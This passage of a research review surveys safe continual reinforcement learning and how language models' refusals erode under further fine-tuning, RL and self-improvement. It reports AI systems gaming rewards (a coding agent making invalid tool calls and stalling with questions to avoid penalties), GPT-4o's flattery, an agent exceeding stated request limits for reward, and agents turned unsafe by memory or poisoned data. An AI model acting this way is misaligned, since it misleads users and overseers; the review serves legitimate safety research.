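CPO's cost limit may contribute little to its heavy forgetting. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID also train under a limit, and they forgot roughly as much as plain PPO. CPO is based on a different learning algorithm, TRPO, and its half-cheetah policy used a larger network. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO forgets more on the ant because it learns each task faster and so has more to lose.

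A speed limit is also a poor test of whether a robot has learned to act safely, because a robot that runs badly stays under the limit anyway. Experience replay had a fairly low total cost on the half-cheetah, but its reward was only about a quarter of PPO's. PPO's total cost fell from 20,007 on the intact robot to 903 without the front leg, even though PPO ignores cost in both cases.

These totals are useful only for comparing methods. The intact robot trained with PPO ended up averaging about 3.9 metres per second, assuming the usual 1,000 steps per episode. At that speed it would probably exceed the speed limit far more than 20,007 times in a million steps, so the totals are more likely sums of averages than counts of violations.

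The setting is also easier than real use because task changes are announced. The constraints are soft, so the results can't show whether any method would be good enough for a rule that must never be broken.

### The 2025 study

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, provides a partial check. It compared CPO, PPO with EWC, and Safe EWC on the half-cheetah and the ant. On the intact half-cheetah, total costs were 787 for CPO, 25,044 for PPO with EWC and 680 for Safe EWC. Between visits, CPO's reward dropped by 46.6% and Safe EWC's by 19.6%.

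Safe EWC violated the limit more than CPO on the first visit to the intact robot but less by the fourth. This is some of the best evidence in either study that a robot can retain safe behavior across tasks, although three more periods of practice could also explain the change.

Some results changed between the studies. For the half-cheetah without its front leg, Safe EWC had a total cost of 17 and CPO had 630 in the 2025 study, compared with 359 and 39 in the 2026 study. The later study tuned its settings differently, which may be enough to reverse the ranking.

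The results for the ant agree better, but CPO's figures are the same in both papers apart from rounding. The 2026 paper therefore seems to reuse the earlier runs rather than replicate them independently.

The 2025 study removed whole legs from the robot because a single policy could learn to handle every version when only mass or friction changed. Forgetting may be a much smaller problem for a delivery robot with slightly worn wheels than for one that loses a wheel.

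### A bound on violations in a changing world

The theory of constrained Markov decision processes also links violations to the amount of change. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, allow the transition probabilities, reward and cost to vary from one episode to the next. Their algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that outdated data can't mislead it. For a world with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the total violation over *M* episodes grows no faster than

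*M*^(2/3) · *B*^(1/3)

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the world, the length of an episode and the safety margin. *B* measures how much the world and its best policy change in total. If there are *N* abrupt changes and nothing else varies, *B* is at most proportional to *N*. Eight times as many changes therefore double the bound.

Suppose the delivery robot's building changes once every 1,000 trips. *M* trips include *M*/1,000 changes, so the bound on total violation grows as *M*^(2/3) · (*M*/1,000)^(1/3) = *M*/10. The bound on the average violation per trip therefore does not shrink as the robot learns. If the building changed only once, the per-trip bound would approach zero.

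The algorithm must be given a limit on the total change in advance, and in every episode some policy must be able to satisfy the constraint by a margin. Because the algorithm discards old estimates when it restarts, the bound does not guarantee any advantage when an old task returns.

A more serious weakness is that an unusually safe episode can cancel out a violation in another. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) doesn't allow this offsetting, since avoiding one collision doesn't undo an earlier one. Its bound on violations is of order √*T* + *C* for *T* episodes, where *C* measures how far the rewards and costs depart from fixed reference values. The bound assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover a robot that loses a leg.

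Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, go further and prove zero net violation, again with cancellation, by having the algorithm aim for a stricter limit than necessary. But their main theorem requires more than 10⁴⁰ episodes, even in a world with two states, two actions and two steps per episode.

### Has anyone tested a filter on the same tasks?

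None of the eight methods in the 2026 study uses a shield or a filter. Testing one might give mixed results, because a shield for the half-cheetah needs a model of how each action affects its speed, and that model would be wrong as soon as the robot lost a leg.

No published experiment appears to have tested both kinds of constraint on a sequence of tasks in which old tasks return after long training on others. The closest is *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), in which an agent crosses a small grid where some squares may contain lava. The layout changes each episode. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping into lava.

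The shield starts as an empty table. Whenever the agent makes a fatal move, the shield records the move and the situation and blocks that combination from then on. Shperberg and colleagues compared the shield with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and WCSAC, which trains the policy to avoid the worst outcomes. They averaged each result over five runs.

The shielded agent never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. It was also the only agent to converge quickly on the best route. CPO found a reasonable but slower solution, and WCSAC made fewer mistakes overall only because it almost never moved. In a version with three possible goals, the other agents learned to stand still, while the shielded agent learned the best policy after about 30,000 steps on average.

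The three-goal version supports the claim in the group's *A Rule-based Shield* (2022) that information about which actions are dangerous can remain valid when the task changes, even though the useful actions depend on the task. An external table keeps that information even if the policy's weights change.

However, the grid favours such a table. The agent learns immediately which move was fatal, and the same situations recur exactly. The researchers also hide the lava so that what the agent learns about one square can't carry over to another, which removes the main advantage of a trained policy. Because the layout changes every episode, the agent never spends long enough on one task to lose a habit it learned on another.

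*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives a simpler example, with a pole balanced on a cart. In the original task, the learned policy was safe in all 100 test runs, both with and without a shield. In a longer version of the task, the shielded policy was still safe in every run, but the unshielded policy was safe in almost none. The physics in the shield's model still applied, so the test could expose weaknesses in the learned policy but not in that model.

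In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied gravity, friction, mass and other physical properties between episodes. Their shield estimates the current dynamics from recent movements. They started from a method that trains under a cost limit and added a further safety penalty in training, the shield, or both. They also compared these versions with six existing methods, including CPO and PPO-Lag.

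The combination gave the best balance of reward and safety, including in tests with more obstacles and physical properties outside the training range. Either addition alone also reduced violations, but by less. CPO kept violations low in these tests but sacrificed reward. The study used only three seeds. The policies' weights stayed fixed during the tests, so the results show how well the constraints work in a changed environment but not how well they work under further training.

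## How much of a language model's safety training survives further training?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites later studies that found the same problem in other model families and in models adapted to medicine, finance and law.

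Further training can remove anywhere from almost none to most of a model's refusals. Researchers usually measure this loss by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Most experiments test a model after fine-tuning it once. Only a few train it on one task after another, which is closer to how a system would learn after deployment.

### Losses after one round of fine-tuning

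How much safety training survives depends heavily on the new task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned copies of it on different harmless tasks. The copy trained on school maths problems answered 66.0% of harmful requests, the one trained on Python programming answered 46.4%, and the one trained to label film reviews as positive or negative answered 6.2%.

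The low figure for film reviews is odd, because Bach and colleagues found that examples with very short answers tend to do the most damage. Perhaps a model trained to output one-word labels also gives one-word replies to harmful requests, and the test counts those as safe. In Bach and colleagues' own single-round experiment, which used 3,000 random examples from Dolly, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

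*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that guardrails weakened more when the original safety data was similar to the data used in later training. Choosing dissimilar safety data lowered a harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This is hard to do for a system that learns after release, because the later data doesn't exist yet when the safety training takes place.

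Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They trained one model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Both models learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, so learning a stock refusal looks a lot like memorising any other string.

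They then tried refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request, and continued training on harmless data. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge rated 3 or higher on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale.

| Model and type of refusal | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, explained | 28.8% | 58.7% |
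| Mistral 7B, fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B, explained | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Explained refusals left both models safer at the end, but mostly because the models started out safer. Qwen's harmful share rose more with explained refusals (29.9 percentage points) than with fixed ones (25.6). On a third model, it rose less with explained refusals (25.5 points) than with fixed ones (38.0). All three models lost a large part of their safety training with either kind of refusal.

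Even the end of pretraining can affect how long refusals last. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the amount it had already been trained on. All six then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and afterward they refused about equally often.

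The next stage, ordinary preference training, cut refusals by 32.2 points in the copy last trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy last trained on safety text. The safety text had to come last to have this effect, and the benefit almost disappeared when safety text made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier pretraining. Both copies had looked the same in tests before the preference training, so a developer could not have used those tests to tell which would lose more refusals.

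#### When some of the new data is harmful

Fine-tuning does far more damage when a small part of the data is harmful. Alssum and colleagues found that making 10% of the data harmful raised the attack success rate after the film-review task from 6.2% to 78.3%. The rate reached 76.7% for maths and 86.9% for code. The harmful examples directly teach the model to comply, in addition to any forgetting. A system that learns from its users could receive such examples without anyone noticing.

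The damage can also spread beyond the subject of the training data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that handles both text and images, on harmful data from a narrow domain, and it then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Its misalignment score was 70.71 in tests that combined images and text but 41.19 in text-only tests, so a developer who tested only text would have underestimated the problem. Substantial damage again occurred when just 10% of the data was harmful. Later training on harmless data reduced the bad behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

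### Losses over a sequence of tasks

Small losses can add up over repeated rounds. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages the model's refusal rate, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. The score started at 91.4 and fell after each round, to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9.

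A test after the first domain would have shown a loss of 13 points, about a fifth of the eventual 66.5-point loss. The order of the first three domains made little difference, as all six orderings left the model with a score between 40.5 and 44.9.

The trend is more informative than the exact scores, because the starting score looks too high. Even with perfect refusals and no bias, a model would need a truthfulness score of 74.2% to average 91.4. Bach and colleagues measured between 38% and 50% for newer models on the same truthfulness benchmark, although they tested the models after fine-tuning and may have scored the answers differently.

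Bach and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. With plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged over the four stages was 36.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, 44.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6% for Qwen3 4B. These averages don't show whether safety got steadily worse. For Llama, the standard deviation was 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the stages, so its safety must have varied widely from one task to the next.

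Four or five rounds is still a short sequence. At one update every five hours, Cursor's coding model could go through five updates in about a day.

### Does reinforcement learning preserve more?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. These answers were already fairly probable, so the model may need to change less to learn the task.

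*RL's Razor* (2025) tested this idea by comparing four training methods on science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own current answers, and two learned from a fixed set. All four reached similar performance on the task, but the on-policy methods changed the model less and preserved more of its earlier knowledge. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ.

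*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found substantially less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, across several tasks and model families, and attributed the difference mainly to on-policy data. The main reason was not the KL penalty that many reinforcement-learning methods use to discourage the model from moving away from a reference model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because training also fits the style of the examples.

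These results are about knowledge and skills. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-matched comparison for safety. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour afterwards, including refusals, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction.

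Supervised training changed these measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted clearly under supervised training and three under reinforcement learning. About half of the supervised shifts were improvements. All three clear shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but made up more facts.

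#### A closer look at the refusal results

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks maintains or even improves safety. On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training. But the average hides a split between models. Pooling their five test sets gives these harmful-reply rates for each reinforcement-learning run:

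| Starting model | Task (algorithm) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths (GRPO) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Maths (GRPO) | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Code (GRPO) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Maths (GRPO) | 9.8% | 13.8% |

The whole improvement comes from a maths model that answered most harmful requests to begin with. The other four runs made the model slightly less safe, including the three that started from an instruction-tuned chat model. Those three are the relevant cases for a developer who wants to preserve existing refusals.

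The increases are still small compared with those from supervised training. Two supervised models built on the same 32B chat model gave harmful replies 25.0% and 44.1% of the time. But other teams trained those two models with different data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting little change. For a given prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each kind of answer *r* the probability

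*p*_new(*r*) ∝ *p*_old(*r*) · exp(*g*(*r*)/*β*)

where *g*(*r*) is the answer's chance of being correct and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore shifts probability towards correct answers. Suppose half of a model's correct answers are safe, and so are half of its incorrect ones. Making the correct answers more likely then leaves the safe share at one half.

However, the formula applies only to prompts that appear in training, and a set of maths problems contains no harmful requests. Whether the model still refuses such requests depends on how changes to the shared weights affect other prompts, which the theory doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues did see reinforcement learning erode refusals in their small model, although they trained it to compute greatest common divisors and included a KL penalty.

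### When breaking the rule earns more reward

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that, unlike maths problems, give a model an incentive to break a safety rule. In one task, an agent completes jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of requests. The agent can finish the job within the limit, but exceeding the limit gets more work done and earns more reward.

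Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on such tasks with reinforcement learning, either with the task reward alone or with a penalty of 1 for any violation.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the stated rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when more requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

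The policy trained on task reward alone got better at the task, so a developer who tracked only performance would have seen steady progress. With the penalty, the policy mostly kept to the strict limit and still used extra requests when the instructions allowed them. In principle, a penalty makes obeying the rule the best strategy only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule.

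Mixing in tasks where reward and rule did not conflict delayed the violations. After the same amount of training, the agent committed profitable violations (those that earn more reward than any permitted solution could) in 18.8% of runs when a quarter of the tasks contained a conflict, compared with 81.3% when all of them did. With continued training, the rate for the quarter mixture rose to 97.9% after 128 updates. This is a concern for systems that keep learning, because even occasional conflicts may lead to violations if training goes on long enough.

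Adding the penalty only after the agent had learned to break the rule reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. The agent trained with the penalty from the start also behaved more safely on new kinds of tasks. In one set, where the requirements for evidence and approval changed while the agent was working, it completed 89.1% of tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone.

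Shen tested obedience to stated limits, which is different from refusing harmful requests. Other studies, cited by Elcock and colleagues, found that flawed rewards led to flattery, deception and wider misbehaviour. One of them, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), reports broad misalignment after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. Training with rewards that a model can exploit therefore can't be assumed to cause only the small average shifts seen after training on checkable maths and programming.

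### Methods that protect refusals in one round

Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task in continual learning and the user's data as the second. They consider a company that fine-tunes models on examples its customers supply. The company controls the training and can keep its own safety data.

They first trained three base models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that only look suspicious. Then they fine-tuned each model on a customer task using one of several methods:

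- **DER** (dark experience replay) replays stored safety examples and also stores the safe model's output scores for them.
- **Refresh Learning** replays safety examples too, and makes the model partly unlearn before each learning step.
- **A-GEM** compares each update with stored safety examples. If the update would make the model worse on them, it removes the conflicting part.
- **EWC** penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety.
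- **LwF** (learning without forgetting) keeps the model's internal activations on the customer's data close to those of the safe model.
- **MagMax** merges models after training. For each weight, it takes whichever change from the base model was largest during the two stages.

The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B on harmless customer data. The first number is the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the number in brackets is the score on the customer's task.

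| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% (22.0) | 0.2% (87.3) | 0.0% (20.1) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8) | 2.2% (90.4) | 9.3% (14.6) |

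The three methods that keep safety examples prevented nearly all of the loss. EWC did much worse on maths, and on code it cut the model's programming score by more than half. Merging reduced the damage, but less than replay did.

#### Why DER came out best

On harmless data, A-GEM was about as good as DER and slightly better at the customer's tasks. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, DER's attack success rate was 2.3% for maths, 5.9% for film reviews and 1.7% for code, while A-GEM's rose to 16.6%, 15.0% and 6.8%.

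The two methods use their stored examples differently. A-GEM only blocks the part of an update that conflicts with them, so it can't restore safety that the model has already lost. DER adds a term to the loss at every step:

*L* = *L*_task + *λ* · average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

Here *x* is a stored harmful request with its refusal, *f*(*x*) is the current model's scores for every possible next token, and *z* is the safe model's scores for the same tokens. This term penalizes the model more the further it drifts from its old responses. The safe model's scores contain more information than the refusal alone because they show how likely that model was to produce each alternative token.

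Most of the benefit probably comes from the replay itself. Alssum and colleagues also tested SafeInstr, which simply mixes safety examples into the training data. When 10% of the data was harmful, attacks on models trained with SafeInstr succeeded 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 76.7% to 86.9% after plain fine-tuning. DER's stored scores may explain its further improvement on maths and code, but on film reviews the difference was only half a percentage point.

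DER was also among the most robust methods as the harmful share grew. On maths with 30% harmful data, its attack success rate was 4.8%. A rival called Lisa, which alternates between safety training and the customer's task, reached 7.1%. LwF collapsed, going from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. (LwF's attack success rates for harmless data and for 10% harmful data are identical on all three tasks, so one set may have been copied by mistake.)

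Replay doesn't need much data. DER normally stored safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 examples for maths. Reducing that to 50 raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to 3.5% when 10% of the maths data was harmful.

However, DER makes the model refuse more harmless requests. After training with 10% harmful data, models trained with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, while those trained with LwF refused at most 3.0%. DER's memory contains only harmful requests and refusals, which may teach the model to refuse too readily. Also storing some suspicious-sounding but harmless requests with helpful answers might reduce the problem.

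DER also worked on the other two models. For the maths task, it cut the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. All three models are old and small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the study covers only three tasks. Each model went through only one round of customer training, whereas a system with daily updates would go through hundreds, relying on the same few hundred examples to protect it each time.

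### Protection over several rounds

Bach and colleagues tried to preserve safety without storing any safety examples. Their method leaves out the training examples that would change the model most. For each batch, it first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. It then computes a gradient for each remaining example and trains only on the examples whose gradient size is closest to the median, keeping about a fifth of the batch.

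They compared this with several alternatives on their four-task sequence. One alternative, O-LoRA, gives each new task its own added weights and keeps them orthogonal to those of earlier tasks. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
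| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection is the fairest comparison because it also trains on less data, which by itself helps preserve safety. Choosing examples with medium gradients reduced the attack success rate well below that of random selection on all three models, with little or no loss on the new tasks. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients reduced it further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but the models learned the tasks slightly less well. Selecting examples by gradient increases computation by about 51%.

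Clipping large gradients was much less effective than leaving out the examples that produced them, and lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. A clipped gradient keeps its direction, so the model may still learn whatever in the example weakens its refusals.

The KL penalty had almost no effect here, but in Elcock and colleagues' single-round experiments a strong one cut the average change in behaviour from 4.68 to 2.29 points. Weaker penalties helped less in those experiments, so the strength of the penalty may explain the difference. A KL penalty also preserves the old model's faults, and Elcock and colleagues found that it reduced some improvements along with the damage.

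EWC is similarly inconsistent. It halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 but barely changed it for Llama. On a broader set of attacks, Llama's attack success rate was slightly higher with EWC (31.0%) than with plain fine-tuning (27.8%). Guo, Wu and Yiu found only a modest benefit over three domains, with a safety score of 52.1 instead of 43.6.

The SafeAnchor method combines several protections. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changes to the added weights most affect safety, then removes most of the part of each update that lies along those directions. An extra loss term keeps the model's responses to the safety examples close to its earlier ones. After training on each domain, SafeAnchor recomputes the sensitive directions and tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If refusals have dropped by more than 5%, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples.

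After further training on three domains, Llama 2 had a safety score of 85.2 with SafeAnchor and 43.6 without it. SafeAnchor lowered its performance on the new domains by 1.3 points. After five domains, the safety score with SafeAnchor was 81.6, so the method slowed the loss to about 2 points per domain but did not stop it.

Springer and colleagues argue that later updates can bend back towards sensitive directions. When Guo, Wu and Yiu did not recompute the directions after each domain, the score after three domains was 80.1. The original directions therefore provided most of the protection, at least over a short sequence, though the other safeguards were still active.

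Mixing 10% safety examples into the training data for every domain was much less effective, scoring 64.8 after three domains and 50.9 after five. That seems to contradict the good results for replay in *Unforgotten Safety*. One likely reason is that the score covers truthfulness and social bias as well as refusals, and examples of refusals may do little to improve truthfulness or reduce bias. The longer sequence of domains could also matter. Neither Bach and colleagues nor Guo, Wu and Yiu tested DER, the most successful single-round method.

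The advantage of on-policy data suggests that replay could also be improved by storing the model's own answers instead of someone else's. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on a standard sequence of tasks for language models. With plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks. Replaying its own answers, in an amount equal to 10% of the data, reduced the loss to 0.65 points. With 1%, the loss was 2.29 points, about 46% less than with ordinary replay. The experiment measured task performance, but a developer could store a model's own refusals in the same way.

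## What happens when a system learns from its users or its own experience?

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the training data. A system that learns in use gets its data from its users' reactions and the tasks it encounters, and nobody selects either for safety. The best-documented failure of this kind of learning is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

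On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what the company thought had gone wrong.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

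Some made-up numbers show how a new signal can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. If they make up 30%, flattery raises it by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.01, and training starts to favour flattery even though the main signal still scores it 0.2 lower. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

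The tests before release mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the model had just been trained to improve.

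After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It didn't have to repair the new weights because it still had the old ones.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since added tests for flattery and said that behaviour problems can now block a launch, even if the measurements look good.

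### Products that update several times a day

GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, but Cursor's models are updated much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

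Cursor's training method is a reason to release often, because its estimate of how to improve the model is valid only for data that the current version produced. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more data. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor's model could go through 24 to 32 cycles in the roughly two days that OpenAI needed to recognise the fault in GPT-4o.

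Cursor's coding agent, Composer, found at least two ways to earn reward without doing better work. In one case, Jackson and colleagues had originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a failure earned a negative reward and a discarded example earned none. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

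The second trick looked more like caution. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from continuing to ask, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. A safety test that only checked for reckless edits would probably have shown an improvement.

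Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a simulator, because people with work to finish complain when the model cheats. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but complaints don't expose behaviour that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Refusals could wear away in the same way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object to a refusal, usually for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving in after an objection tends to satisfy them, and it gradually refuses less without anyone attacking it. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor reports having seen this happen.

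Developers can train models often without releasing each one. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its own edit suggestions, but each must pass offline tests and trials with GitHub staff and live users before general release.

### Agents that change themselves

Agents can also become less safe by learning from their own work, even without user ratings. Shao and colleagues tested this for each of their four pathways: weights, memory, tools and workflow. The table gives results for two coding agents on a set of harmful programming requests. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a short instruction, which told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety.

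| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither agent had learned from harmful tasks. The first summarised lessons from three rounds of fixing ordinary software bugs. The second spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for programming problems and settled on writing three answers and combining them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful one.

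Self-training, which changes a model's weights, also made every model that Shao and colleagues tested less safe. In two models that wrote and solved their own coding problems, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. That model had only been pretrained beforehand, so it may have had few trained refusals to lose.

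*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) is more informative on this point because it started from three instruction-tuned models. After 500 steps of self-training with either of two methods, their refusal rates had fallen by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%. The paper predicts that longer training would do more damage, but it also reports that the rates had levelled off by step 500, so further decline is speculative.

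Another agent, which operates a computer, trained on tasks based on its own recent failures. Afterwards, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites.

#### How much did the researchers set up?

Some of the most striking results come from situations that researchers constructed. For example, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. A medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases with these histories and in none without them. The experiment shows that a misleading history can change a strong model's behaviour, but not how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

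The researchers also ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations in which its memory grew naturally. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and inferred that refunds earn good ratings. The timing of the collapse is approximate because the researchers tested the agent only every ten rounds, with ten questions each time.

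The tool experiments also used staged scenarios, in which agents first wrote a tool for a harmless job and then got a second job chosen to expose a flaw in it. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The researchers also hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of them, and 69.0% when it was instructed to check for safety first.

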